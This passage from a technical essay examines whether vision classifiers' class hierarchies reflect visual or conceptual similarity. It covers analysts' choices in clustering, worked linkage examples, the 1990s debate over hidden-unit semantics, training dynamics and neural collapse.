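The same network often mixes up "man", "woman", "boy", "girl" and "baby". Fröhlich and colleagues suspected that the pictures were ambiguous, which would explain the confusion without a grouping by meaning. They asked 31 people aged 21 to 66 to label the validation pictures of these classes. Each person filled in the same five questionnaires of 100 pictures. About a third of the pictures were repeats, so the researchers could check whether each person labelled the same picture consistently.

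People made fewer mistakes than the network but in a similar pattern, often confusing boys, girls and babies. When shown a picture again, they repeated their earlier label only 83 per cent of the time, and for one picture of a boy, 71 per cent of them changed their label. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, because participants found at most two slips per 100 pictures in their own answers.

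A network can therefore make humanlike mistakes without having a humanlike concept of a child. The pictures are only 32 pixels square, and it isn't clear at what age a baby becomes a boy or a girl. But the network mistook women for girls as well as girls for women, whereas people seldom took a woman for a girl. Fröhlich and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that many of the women in the collection wear bikinis, so the network may treat a clothed woman as a girl.

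### What training adds

The best reply to this view is that, in Brust and Denzler's own results, the networks' confusions correlate more strongly with WordNet (0.39) than with the image-only measures (0.21). If the networks merely grouped pictures that look alike, we would expect the reverse. Brust and Denzler attribute this to the network's capacity for abstraction, which they compare to the repeated abstraction that produces a taxonomy.

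I think this shows that training takes a network beyond pixels and rough layout, but not that it takes it beyond appearance. The image measures capture visual similarity poorly. Brust and Denzler point out that moving a picture by a single pixel can greatly change its pixel-by-pixel distance from other pictures, and even from the original. They left out better measures that rely on human judgement because they couldn't be sure that people separate how things look from what they mean. A network that had learned to detect a visible feature such as wheels anywhere in a picture would confuse buses with trucks, and this would agree with WordNet much better than a comparison of pixels does.

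GRAPHIC provides similar evidence. Fröhlich and colleagues scored how well confusions stay within a given set of groups. The division into natural and man-made classes scored moderate to high in every layer, while random groups of the same sizes scored about 0.3. They interpret 0.3 as weak group structure, but with two groups their formula gives one third even when confusions are unrelated to the groups, so the random groups probably have no structure. The natural and man-made division is clearly better than chance. Dividing classes by origin sounds conceptual, but natural and man-made things also differ in their outlines and surroundings.

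A finer test would keep the local details the same while changing the category. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) does this with pairs of pictures made from identical pieces, arranged to show, for example, a wolf in one and something else in the other. The study measured how much more similar a network's feature vectors are for two pictures of the same category than for two of different categories, whatever pieces they contain. This difference in similarity was larger in networks that are better at using the overall arrangement, with a correlation of 0.80 at the last layer. In those networks, the groups can't come from texture alone. But an arrangement of pieces is a shape, which is still part of a picture's appearance.

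*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, 2026) is harder to reconcile with this view. The study broke down the similarities that 162 vision models find between objects into a small number of dimensions, such as a property that some objects have and others lack. The dimensions shared by many models depended more on conceptual properties than those specific to particular models did. We would not expect this if networks agreed only because of shared backgrounds and colours. However, the shared dimensions could be more conceptual than the others and still be largely visual.

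Training networks with different class trees has given mixed results. Wan and colleagues got better accuracy with a tree built from output weights than with WordNet's, and took this as a sign that visual relationships are more useful. In *HCL-FF*, which uses a different training method, WordNet's tree did best, the tree built from weights came close, and a tree built from the similarity of class names in text did slightly worse.

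### Whether looks and meaning can be separated

A relationship between two classes can usefully be called conceptual if they belong together for a reason that their looks and usual surroundings don't explain. The term can't mean "learned from something other than pictures", because an ordinary image classifier learns only from pixels and labels. Things that people define by function, such as grates, would be good candidates for a test.

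People also categorise partly by appearance. Deselaers and Ferrari cite prototype theory, from cognitive science, which says that people agree on a typical example of a fairly specific category such as "bird", and recognise it by its shape and feathers as well as its ability to fly. They don't agree on a typical example of a broad category such as "animal". If feathers are part of the concept of a bird, it may be pointless to ask whether a network's group of birds is visual or conceptual. The question makes more sense for "animal", whose members look less alike.

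Some evidence suggests that the distinction between visual and conceptual isn't purely subjective. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, extracted dimensions from the choices that people and networks made when picking the odd one out of three objects. Two experts, who didn't know which dimensions came from people, labelled each one as visual, semantic, mixed or unclear, and agreed 82 per cent of the time. Word vectors learned only from text could also be used to separate the semantic dimensions from the visual ones, with up to 90 per cent accuracy for the human dimensions. But this check left out the mixed and unclear dimensions. It shows that some dimensions are clearly visual and others clearly semantic, and the disputed groups may well lie in between.

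One of those dimensions shows how a group can look conceptual at first. In the network VGG-16, the dimension that best matched the human one for animals also gave high values to cages and mesh, while the human dimension gave high values only to animals. Someone who saw only the pictures that scored highest on the network's dimension might reasonably have called it "animal".

A network's class relationships may reflect meaning even when they differ from WordNet's. Brust and Denzler distinguish semantic similarity, which depends only on the "is a kind of" hierarchy, from semantic relatedness, which covers any link in meaning. Wine and goblets are related in this wider sense, as are fish and boats. WordNet's hierarchy doesn't include such links, so comparing a network with it will make them look like failures to capture meaning.

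The pairing of birds and planes is also ambiguous. A network might group them because of the sky or their outstretched wings, while a person might group them because both fly. Replacing the sky behind the birds with grass would at least show how much of the relationship depends on the background.

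## The view that the reader supplies the relationships

Sceptics accept that a trained network produces more similar numbers for some classes than for others, but they doubt that these numbers form groups such as "animals" and "vehicles" until a researcher has processed and interpreted them. To turn the numbers into a labelled tree of classes, the researcher has to choose a layer, a distance measure, a merging rule, an order for the classes, where to cut the tree and what to call the branches. Most of these choices have several reasonable options, and the researcher already knows what a sensible result would look like.

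Even an honest researcher will probably publish a tree that looks sensible, but look for a bug or try another setting if the tree looks strange. Published trees will then match human categories better than trees from a typical analysis of the same networks.

### Choosing the numbers

Wan and colleagues build their trees from the output weights, but earlier layers can give different relationships. Fröhlich and colleagues, for example, found a strong arrow from "flatfish" to "man" that ran through the earlier layers of their network.

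With networks that learned from captioned pictures, the researcher must also decide whether to represent a class by its pictures or by written descriptions. Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, built a tree of classes each way for 13 such networks. They measured the difference between the two trees by the fewest changes needed to turn one into the other, scaled from 0 (identical) to 1. Two random trees of 1,000 classes score about 0.54, and the picture tree and description tree of the same network scored between 0.56 and 0.65 on average. Separate parts of the network process pictures and text, so both trees may be accurate, but a reader who sees only one will have little idea of the other.

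Then there is the distance. Suppose three classes have the vectors a = (1, 0), b = (3, 0) and c = (1, 1). By the cosine, a is closest to b, because they point in the same direction. By straight-line distance, a is closest to c, which is 1 away, while b is 2 away. Wan and colleagues remove this conflict by scaling every weight vector to a length of 1. For vectors of that length,

‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

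so both measures rank the pairs of classes in the same order, although the trees can still differ once classes merge into groups. Schwalbe and colleagues chose the cosine because their networks' training uses it, which is a good reason, since it doesn't depend on how the tree looks. There are many other measures. One complaint in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, an article on comparing brains and AI models, is that the literature is "hopelessly replete with competing methods".

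A researcher with four layers, two distances and three merging rules to choose from can already make 24 trees, before ordering or naming anything.

### One table of distances, three trees

The merging rule can matter as much as the data. Here is a made-up table of distances between four classes:

| | Plane | Cat | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Plane | – | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Cat | – | – | 0.90 |

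Bird and plane are the closest pair, so they merge first under any of the usual linkage rules. The rules differ in how they measure the distance from this pair to each other class. Single linkage uses the distance to the nearer member of the pair, complete linkage uses the distance to the further one, and average linkage uses the mean of the two.

| Rule | Pair to cat | Pair to ship | Next to join |
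|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.45 | 0.50 | cat |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.63 | ship |
| Complete | 0.85 | 0.76 | ship |

Single linkage adds the cat to the group of bird and plane because the cat is close to the bird, however far it is from the plane. Average linkage adds the ship instead and leaves the cat out. A reader who saw the group of bird, plane and ship might well call it "things photographed against blue".

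If the distance between bird and cat is lowered from 0.45 to 0.39, they become the closest pair and merge first. Under average linkage, the plane is 0.625 from that pair but only 0.50 from the ship, so plane and ship merge next. The tree now has one branch of animals and one of vehicles. Single linkage still doesn't produce this split, because the plane is only 0.40 from the bird and joins the animals before it can merge with the ship.

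With values between 0.40 and 0.41, bird and plane merge first, and the cat joins them before the ship does, even under average linkage. Changing one of the six distances by 0.06 is thus enough to make average linkage produce three different trees, one of which looks like a discovery about animals and vehicles. With only a few pictures of each class, a different sample could easily cause a change of that size.

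Researchers who publish these methods make such choices partly by looking at the results. Kang and Lin considered the minimum, maximum and average similarity as merging rules. They chose the average as an adjustable compromise and added that it worked well in the domains they had tried. The adjustment is a threshold, r, that lets several groups merge at once when their similarities are nearly equal. With r at 0.1, classes C, D and E in their six-class example merge in one step instead of two. When they tried six values of r on WideResNet28, the trees became shallower and wider as r rose. They recommend a low value because a high one may cause "inaccurate combinations", but the only standard for judging whether a combination is accurate is what people expect.

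### Ordering and cutting

A tree specifies which groups merge, but not which branch goes on the left. An illustrator can swap the two branches at any merger without changing the tree, so a tree of four classes can be drawn in 8 orders and a tree of ten in 512. All three trees in the example can be drawn in the order cat, bird, plane, ship. A reader who looked only at the order would see animals on one side and vehicles on the other, even in the trees that join the bird to the plane first.

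The researcher turns a tree into groups by cutting it at some height. With the original distances, average linkage joins bird and plane at 0.40, adds ship at 0.63 and adds cat at 0.73. A cut at 0.5 groups only bird and plane, while a cut at 0.7 groups all three "blue" classes and leaves cat on its own.

Confusion matrices require similar decisions. In Blocks, the program by Alsallakh and colleagues, the user sets the number of blocks, and an algorithm finds the division that makes them as dense as possible. The user can also put the colours on a logarithmic scale and surround each filled cell with a faint halo. The halo makes blocks easier to see, but the researchers warn that it may add shade to empty cells. These display settings affect how orderly the matrix looks without changing the number of mistakes in each block.

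### When plausibility decides

Schwalbe and colleagues distinguish a tree's plausibility (how well it matches what people expect) from its faithfulness (how well it reflects what the network computes). In their experiments, more plausible trees tended to be less faithful. If a researcher chooses a tree for its plausibility, that plausibility is not a finding about the network.

Blocks makes this kind of selection part of the procedure. The program orders the matrix by WordNet or another ready-made hierarchy. If none exists, or that order reveals no blocks, the user can sort the matrix instead. The user can then sort again inside a large block and keep the sub-blocks that look plausible. A matrix can therefore end up with recognisable blocks whether or not WordNet fits it. Deng and colleagues, by contrast, kept WordNet's order and reported the stripes that didn't fit.

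The hierarchy can change too. Alsallakh and colleagues suggest using Blocks to restructure ImageNet's hierarchy to better reflect visual similarity. They found, for instance, that the existing hierarchy keeps two groups of fruit on separate branches although networks often confuse their members. Such restructuring is a sensible way to improve a hierarchy, but once someone has edited it to match the network, agreement between the two is no longer evidence that the network learned relationships humans would recognise.

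Plausibility can also rule a tree out. Kang and Lin compared their method with one that Cavalin and Oliveira published in 2018, which treats two classes as similar if their rows in the confusion matrix are similar:

distance(i, j) = √Σₖ (Mᵢₖ − Mⱼₖ)²

Here Mᵢₖ is the entry in row i and column k. Kang and Lin applied this formula to ResNet10, a CIFAR-10 network, and dismissed the resulting tree in one sentence: "It is hard to justify such a hierarchy."

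Kang and Lin objected to the tree, but they could have objected to the distance formula before any tree was drawn. Most of each row's total is in the cell for correct answers, so the formula mainly measures how accurate the network is on the two classes. If we use rates instead of counts, two classes that the network gets right 90 per cent of the time and never confuses with each other are about 1.28 apart. Two classes that it gets right 97 per cent of the time and mistakes for each other 2 per cent of the time are about 1.34 apart, so the pair that the network never confuses counts as the more similar one.

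The standard for a sensible grouping can also shift from one tree to the next. Kang and Lin applied their method to programs that identify languages. They approved of one tree for grouping Hindi with Telugu, as two languages of India, and of another for grouping English with German, as two Germanic languages. Yet Hindi is related by ancestry to English and German, and Telugu is not. When a tree of musical genres grouped jazz with classical music, they cited a Wikipedia passage about jazz's classical roots. Each reason is fair enough, but a researcher with so many kinds of reason to choose from could defend almost any grouping.

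Wan and colleagues had to explain an implausible tree of their own. The output weights of a ResNet10 with 93.64 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 grouped frog, cat and airplane, while those of a WideResNet with 97.62 per cent accuracy separated all the animals from all the vehicles. They concluded that more accurate networks have more visually sensible weights. That may be true, but two networks are too few to establish it, and Kang and Lin's results suggest that it isn't the whole explanation. They built a tree from the confusions of a ResNet10 with the same accuracy, instead of from its weights, and got exactly the tree that Wan and colleagues' method gives for the WideResNet. So the less accurate network's mistakes reflected the sensible grouping, even though the tree built from its weights didn't show it.

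Researchers can select for plausible relationships even when they measure plausibility explicitly. Schwalbe and colleagues compared verbal descriptions of concepts from WordNet, from a language model and from both. They judged these options partly by classification accuracy and partly by the plausibility of the resulting trees, and used WordNet's descriptions for their general collections. They report this openly, and the language model's descriptions also gave lower accuracy, so the effect on their results may be small.

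### Naming the branches

Both common ways of naming a branch always return a name. One, used by Wan and colleagues and by Kang and Lin, takes the nearest WordNet category that covers every class below the branch, even if that category is as vague as "whole" or "entity". The name depends only on the list of classes, so a branch of a random tree with the same classes would get the same name. Naming a branch therefore does not test whether the classifier learned that category.

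A specific name is still some evidence, because random groups tend to get vague ones, but how strong that evidence is depends on the set of classes. CIFAR-10 has six animals and four vehicles. Of the 45 possible pairs, 15 are two animals and 6 are two vehicles, so nearly half of random pairs would get a name at least as specific as "animal" or "vehicle". One sensible pair is therefore weak evidence. A clean split of all ten classes into animals and vehicles is much stronger evidence, since merging groups at random would produce it about once in 945 attempts. In the four-class example, random merging would produce a clean split one time in nine.

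Schwalbe and colleagues use the other method, which takes the closest word from a concept bank. Their bank is a large set of WordNet nouns and adjectives. A network trained on captioned pictures turns these words into vectors that can be compared with the vectors for pictures. The researchers represent each branch by the average of its two children's vectors and match it to a word with a similar vector. No two branches may share a word, so a branch can lose its closest match to another branch. In one tree of the CIFAR-10 classes, this method put bird and deer under "avifaunal", an adjective for the bird life of a region.

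The procedure has to name every branch, even if the closest word fits poorly. Readers can at least see a problem when a branch containing a bird and a deer is named "avifaunal". WordNet's shared ancestor for the two is "vertebrate", and that name would have made the same branch look reasonable.

Wan and colleagues propose a way to test the name given to a fork in the tree. They guess what the fork means, such as "animal or vehicle", collect pictures of classes the network has never seen, and check which way each picture goes. With a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, 80 to 95 per cent of the pictures of new animals and vehicles went the right way. The name could have failed this test, so the result is informative. But when they tested pictures of seashores, 88 per cent went to a branch they describe as vehicles with a blue background, usually ending at "ship", so "vehicle" is only part of what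 that branch responds to.

If a name does badly, their instructions are to "repeat with a different hypothesis", which risks accepting a name that passes by chance. Suppose the test uses five new classes, and a meaningless name has an even chance of being right about each. It will get all five right one time in 32. If someone tries ten such names, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one will pass. A name found this way needs a further test on classes the researcher hasn't used yet.

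### An older argument about hidden units

Philosophers argued about similar trees in the 1990s, when networks were much smaller. One of the main examples was NETtalk, a program that learned to read English aloud. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, trained it to produce the sound of the middle letter in a sequence of seven. It had a layer of 80 hidden units between its input and output, whose activity is comparable to a feature vector. Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged this activity for each of 79 letter-sound pairings, then clustered the averages using straight-line distance and complete linkage. The tree separated vowels from consonants completely. Vowels were grouped mostly by letter, while the consonant groups depended more on sound.

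In an early check of stability, Sejnowski and Rosenberg also repeated the analysis on three networks with different random starting weights. The trained weights were completely different, but the trees were the same apart from "some differences in the details". The split between vowels and consonants therefore can't be an accident of the starting weights.

The researchers' choices might explain part of the result. Image classifiers learn from one-hot labels, but NETtalk's correct answers described each sound by features such as "nasal" or "high", and used different marks for vowels and for other letters, so they already contained much of the difference between vowels and consonants. The researchers also chose to average activity by letter-sound pair, and a tree of those pairs can't show whether the network organises its activity by something else, such as position in the word.

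Jeffrey Elman's 1990 network, which learned to predict the next word in simple sentences, is closer to an image classifier in this respect. The input codes for words contained no information about which words were alike, yet clustering the network's hidden activity separated nouns from verbs.

The philosopher Paul Churchland built a theory of meaning on this kind of work. In his theory, a concept is a position in a space of neural activity, and concepts with close positions are similar in meaning. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, object that things are always similar in some respect, so we can't infer anything about meaning from closeness until we know what the dimensions stand for. They use Churchland's own diagram of a space of faces as an example. If one dimension is nose width, faces that are close together may look alike. If we replace that dimension with the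 weight of the face's owner, closeness will no longer predict which faces look alike.

They also ask what determines the choice of dimensions. We could describe apples by their place among the colours, or red by its place among the fruits, and the geometry gives no reason to prefer either. Comparing two minds raises a further problem. If you know how far Nebraska is from Guadalajara and I have never heard of Guadalajara, your concept of Nebraska has a dimension that mine lacks.

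Churchland replied that work by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell had decisively answered this challenge. Laakso and Cottrell compared networks by the distances between their activity patterns, which works even if the networks have different numbers of units. (Researchers do much the same when they correlate two classifiers' tables of class distances.) Fodor and Lepore responded that the dimensions of these spaces are neurons, not properties such as the width of a nose. Without further argument, even a perfect match between two networks' activity would not show that the matching states have the same meaning.

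The objection was made against a theory of meaning, but it also applies to class trees, which can be drawn without one. The ten classifiers that place "hen" near other birds share an arrangement, but the reader supplies the label "bird". Shape, feathers or a typical background would fit the numbers equally well.

The arrangement can still be real, and researchers have evidence besides distances. They can change one property at a time and observe the effect, as Fröhlich and colleagues did when they recoloured maple leaves. In the continuing debate over networks' inner structure, Townsend (2023) extended Laakso and Cottrell's method to networks with more varied settings to test Churchland's account and several rivals, including one based on clusters.

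### Fixing the choices in advance

Researchers can answer much of the sceptic's case by writing down their layer, distance, merging rule and cutting height before they see a tree, giving a reason for each, and publishing whatever results. But a choice made in advance can still be arbitrary. If one researcher commits to single linkage and another to average linkage, they will still get different trees from the four-class table. It is safer to run every reasonable combination and report which groups appear in all of them.

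They can also check how much the tree changes from one sample of pictures to another. Suppose the distance between bird and cat follows a bell curve across samples, with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05, while the other distances stay fixed. Average linkage would then group bird, plane and ship about 79 per cent of the time, split animals from vehicles about 16 per cent of the time, and group bird, plane and cat the remaining 5 per cent of the time. Readers would learn far more from these percentages than from any one of the trees. Wu and colleagues propose tests for individual mergers that serve a similar purpose.

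Schwalbe and colleagues argue that averaging over many pictures makes their trees stable, and report that, at most, a class's two nearest siblings swapped places. This is reassuring for large collections, but such a swap can change which groups appear. In the four-class example, the animal and vehicle groups appeared as soon as the cat replaced the plane as the bird's nearest neighbour.

Kang and Lin draw a stronger conclusion from stability. Their trees for ResNet10 and WideResNet28 were similar, which they take as a sign that the trees are "correct". But both networks learned from the same pictures, and trees built by the same method can share features that come from the method. If a group still appears when the network, distance and merging rule change, the analyst is unlikely to have created it. The analyst may still have given it the wrong name, and checking that requires new pictures,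 such as the seashores.

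## How class relationships form during training and why they can fade

A researcher who has chosen a layer, a distance measure and a merging rule still has to choose which epoch to analyse. Networks often train for hundreds of epochs, and the split between animals and artefacts can be clear at one epoch and faint at another. The labels stay the same throughout training and don't mark any pair of classes as more similar than another, so they can't create the split.

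### Four classes in two pairs

A small example shows where it can come from. Take one typical picture each of a tabby cat, a dog, a fire truck and a garbage truck. Describe each picture by a list of numbers, and measure the similarity of two pictures by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Suppose this gives:

| | Tabby | Dog | Fire truck | Garbage truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
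| Tabby | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Dog | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fire truck | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Garbage truck | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |

The classifier is a linear model, so each class's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the picture. The weights start at zero. Gradient descent then repeatedly shifts them a little in the direction that most reduces the squared error between the scores and their targets, which are 1 for the right class and 0 for the other three.

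Each correction also changes the scores of the other pictures, in proportion to their similarity to the corrected one. If a change in the weights raises the "tabby" score of the tabby picture by 1, it also raises the "tabby" score of the dog picture by 0.6 and that of each truck picture by 0.1.

To separate animals from trucks, a score has to go up for both animals and down for both trucks, and here the spillovers mostly help. The tabby gains 1 from its own correction and 0.6 from the dog's, and loses 0.1 to each truck, which makes 1.4. To separate the tabby from the dog, the score has to go up for one and down for the other, so the dog's correction cancels most of the tabby's and leaves 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. These two numbers are eigenvalues of the table. (Another eigenvalue, 1.8, belongs to raising all four scores together, which separates nothing.)

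With small steps, the share of the error that remains after time t is e^(−1.4t) for the split between the pairs and e^(−0.4t) for the split within a pair. The model therefore learns the broad split 3.5 times as fast. Its scores for the tabby picture develop like this:

| Time | Split between pairs learned | Split within pairs learned | "Tabby" | "Dog" | Each truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 33% | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
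| 2 | 94% | 55% | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 86% | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 100% | 98% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The similarity of the pictures determines what the model learns first, so at time 1 the score for "dog" is more than ten times the score for either truck, even though the labels don't encode any resemblance between tabbies and dogs. By time 10 the difference has almost gone, because the labels determine where the model ends up, and they are 0 for both "dog" and "fire truck".

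The output weights change even more. Early on, the weight vectors for "tabby" and "dog" have a cosine of 0.6, like the pictures. The cosine falls to about −0.14 at time 2 and ends at about −0.59, because the model can only tell the two apart by exaggerating the few things that differ between them. The cosine between an animal and a truck ends near −0.03, so a tree built from the final weights would pair the tabby with a truck. Deep networks can avoid this because they adjust their feature vectors as well as their output weights. Still, the same method can produce opposite trees from the same model at different points in training.

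The example depends only on how alike the pictures are, not on what a tabby is, so a group forming early in training is not evidence that the group is conceptual.

### A theory of learning in stages

The best-known mathematical account of this kind of learning was meant to explain how children acquire concepts. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, analysed a network that receives the identity of an item, such as a canary, salmon, oak or rose, and predicts its properties, such as whether it can move or fly. The network has two layers of weights and is otherwise linear. Each distinction among the items, such as animal against plant, has a strength s (a singular value of the table that links items to properties), and broad distinctions usually have larger strengths than fine ones. Starting from a very small value ε,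 the time needed to learn a distinction is approximately:

two layers: t = (τ/s) × ln(s/ε)

one layer: t = τ × ln(s/ε)

Here τ sets the overall speed of learning. A two-layer network takes roughly half as long to learn a distinction that is twice as strong, while a one-layer network learns strong and weak distinctions at about the same time.

The four-class example can learn in stages with only one layer because its assumptions differ from those of Saxe and colleagues. They assume that the inputs are uncorrelated, so the canary's input is as different from the salmon's as from the oak's, and the items resemble one another only in their properties. In an image classifier, the pictures resemble one another but the labels don't. If both the inputs and the labels were uncorrelated, every distinction would have the same strength, and nothing would make even a deep network learn to separate animals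 from vehicles first. The theory therefore supports the general idea that networks learn strong patterns before weak ones, but it doesn't directly describe an ordinary classifier.

Some of its other results carry over, at least loosely. Partway through training, the two-layer network increasingly predicts that a salmon can fly, because it has learned that salmon and canaries are both animals but hasn't yet separated fish from birds. The prediction then falls, much as the "dog" score for the tabby does.

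Saxe and colleagues also found that two networks trained on the same data from small random weights develop nearly identical tables of similarities, even though their individual neurons behave differently. This doesn't happen when the initial weights are large. The finding may help explain why separately trained networks, such as the copies of NETtalk, produce almost the same tree. The theory also applies to data with other structures. When the data are structured as a ring or a grid, the network learns that structure, but a clustering program would still turn it into a tree.

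### Real superclasses against random ones

Malashin and colleagues measured how early real classifiers learn superclasses. They trained four networks as usual on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, then converted each predicted class to its superclass. If a network labelled a tabby as a beagle, it got the class wrong but the superclass, "animal", right. They did the same with their control, the random superclasses of 522, 398 and 80 classes.

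| Network | Correct class | Correct real superclass | Correct random superclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79% | 97.7% | 87.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 96.3% | 83% |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.6% | 97.1% | 86.3% |
| MobileNet-V3 | 75.6% | 97.2% | 86.3% |

The random column looks impressive until one works out what luck alone would give. A network gets the random superclass right whenever it gets the class right, and otherwise with a probability that depends only on the sizes of the groups:

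expected accuracy = p + (1 − p) × (0.522² + 0.398² + 0.080²)

Here p is the accuracy on the individual classes. For ResNet-50 the formula gives 88.2 per cent, close to the 87.6 per cent the researchers measured. The random superclasses therefore contain almost no structure that the network could use, which makes them a suitable control.

The difference in speed is larger than the difference in final accuracy. ResNet-50 reached 95 per cent of its final accuracy on the real superclasses after 6 of its 200 epochs. It needed 64 epochs on the random superclasses because, according to the formula, it first had to get about 70 per cent of the individual classes right. Malashin and colleagues call this head start "hypernym bias". A hypernym is a broader term, such as "animal" for "cat".

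Their choice of three superclasses was somewhat arbitrary, as they acknowledge, so they tried others. Within the animals alone, ResNet-50 reached 95 per cent of its final accuracy after these numbers of epochs:

| Groups of animals | Real groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 46 |
| 4 | 13 | 105 |
| 7 | 20 | 109 |
| 18 | 48 | 114 |

The head start shrinks as the groups get smaller, which fits the idea that broad distinctions are learned first. It also appeared with 72 superclasses of very unequal size taken directly from one level of WordNet (31 epochs against 114). The effect was weaker on CIFAR-100, where each superclass has only five classes.

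The network continues to learn superclasses while it learns classes. Superclass accuracy rose slowly until the end of training, and after the first 10 to 20 epochs, errors on classes and superclasses shrank in similar proportions. If ordinary training produces the broad groups this quickly, teaching them explicitly should mainly help at the start. When Brust and Denzler taught a network the CIFAR-100 hierarchy, it improved faster early on but reached similar final accuracy. Malashin and colleagues attribute Brust and Denzler's larger gain on ImageNet to a training penalty poorly suited to classification.

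Malashin and colleagues tested whether a network first learns blurry outlines, which are enough to tell an animal from a truck, and adds the details later. They blurred pictures and compared checkpoints (saved copies of the network) from early and late in training. The early networks did not depend more on coarse detail than the late ones, for either superclasses or classes.

The control rules out chance, but it doesn't show whether the head start comes from shared appearance or shared meaning. Malashin and colleagues attribute it to visual features that the members of a superclass share. Pictures of all those members activate the same neurons, which therefore learn faster.

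### Whether the early layers are enough

The early appearance of superclasses in training has led to a dispute about which layers produce them. Alsallakh and colleagues noticed that AlexNet's early layers settled within the first two epochs, as blocks of natural objects and artefacts emerged in its confusion matrix. To check whether the early layers were responsible, they trained a linear classifier on each layer's output, a method now called a linear probe. They concluded that early layers separate the broad groups nearly as well as the output layer. Their redesigned AlexNet relied on this finding.

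Malashin and colleagues found no such thing in newer networks. They fitted probes to the layers of a trained ResNet-18, using ten pictures per class, and scored them on the three superclasses:

| Part of the network | Correct superclass |
|---|---|
| Layer group 1 | 73.2% |
| Layer group 2 | 79.6% |
| Layer group 3 | 87.7% |
| Layer group 4 | 95.5% |
| Output | 95.8% |

The probe on the first group of layers beats the accuracy of about 52 per cent that would come from always answering "artefact", so those layers carry some information about superclasses. But it makes more than six times as many mistakes as the output. Probes trained on far more pictures were more accurate overall but showed the same pattern, as did ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer. No intermediate layer matched the top one at any stage of training.

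The two findings may conflict less than they appear to. AlexNet is much less accurate than ResNet-18, so its early layers have a lower accuracy to match, and "nearly as well" is a loose standard. However, the probes do undermine the argument that superclasses come from the early layers because they appear early in training, when those layers settle. The later layers are also changing quickly in those epochs, and they contribute most of the separation.

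The Vision Transformer is an exception, because its first layers identified both classes and superclasses better early in training than at the end. Malashin and colleagues suggest that the network gradually removes surplus information from the part of those layers they probed. If so, a tree built from an early layer could become less recognisable as the network becomes more accurate.

### The match with WordNet rises and then slips

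Accuracy on superclasses shows only whether mistakes stay inside a group. Malashin and colleagues tracked the whole pattern of relationships by correlating distances between classes in the network with those in WordNet at many points in training. The correlation rose sharply in the first five epochs, peaked near 0.6 in the top layers around the middle of training, and then declined.

They computed these distances after compressing the feature vectors to ten dimensions with UMAP, a program that tries to keep neighbouring points together. Straight-line distances between the uncompressed vectors had shown no tendency for the classes to separate as training went on, whereas distances after UMAP showed the trend they expected. One good reason to use UMAP is that it adjusts for how densely the points are packed in different regions. But they also favoured the measure that matched their expectations,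 and UMAP may respond differently to the loose clusters of early training and the tight ones at the end. Two simpler distance measures gave similar correlations, but both also used the compressed vectors.

Filus and Żarski found a similar rise and fall without using UMAP. They tracked the cosines between output weights in six networks over 400 epochs on Mini-ImageNet. This dataset is much smaller than ImageNet, so the epoch numbers for the two aren't comparable. They divide the process into three phases. In the first, the weight vectors of the most similar classes move closer together, until about epoch 15 in convolutional networks and epoch 40 in Vision Transformers. In the second, these vectors move apart again, and in the third, the relationships settle.

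Agreement between the networks' class relationships and WordNet's rose most in roughly the first 25 epochs and then fell slightly, while accuracy kept improving substantially until somewhere between epochs 50 and 100. Filus and Żarski suggest that the networks may be picking up relationships that WordNet's hierarchy leaves out, such as one thing containing another, or that they may be separating similar classes to stop confusing them. The second happens in the four-class model. The drop is small, however, and because the researchers rescaled each table to its own range, a change in a few extreme values could account for some of it.

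The class relationships found in a network depend on whether they are derived from its weights or its mistakes, as well as on the epoch. After five epochs, the output weights of a ResNet-18 already showed clear blocks for animals and artefacts, but the network still readily confused the two. Trees built from the weights and from the confusions would therefore have supported different conclusions about the same network at the same point in training. In SwinV2, a Vision Transformer, the blocks were much weaker after five epochs, but by epoch 200 its table looked almost the same as ResNet-18's.

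Filus and Żarski examined pictures that MobileNetV2 got wrong and found that its mistakes also became more sensible during training, then slightly less so. Early on, it gave typical pictures completely unrelated labels. By epoch 50 it mostly confused related things, and by epoch 299 many of its remaining mistakes involved awkward pictures, such as a dog hidden in a box or a tiny ant among larger objects. A confusion matrix from late in training therefore partly reflects these unusual pictures.

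### Neural collapse

Some researchers keep training a network long after it has stopped making mistakes on the training pictures. The penalty is still slightly above zero at that point, because the network could always be more confident. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 networks this way, using three designs and seven collections of pictures. They found that the last layer moves towards a very simple arrangement, which they named neural collapse.

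The feature vectors of each class move towards their average, so that all pictures of tabbies end up at nearly the same point. The class averages, measured from their common centre, become equally long and equally far apart. Each class's output weights come to point in the same direction as its average. As a result, the network in effect assigns each picture to the class with the nearest average.

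The angle between the averages follows from the symmetry. Take C vectors of length 1 that add up to zero, and suppose each pair has the same cosine, c. The squared length of their sum is zero, and it also equals C + C(C − 1)c, so

c = −1/(C − 1)

With four classes, the cosine between any two class averages is −1/3, and the averages sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes the cosine is about −0.11, and with 1,000 it is about −0.001.

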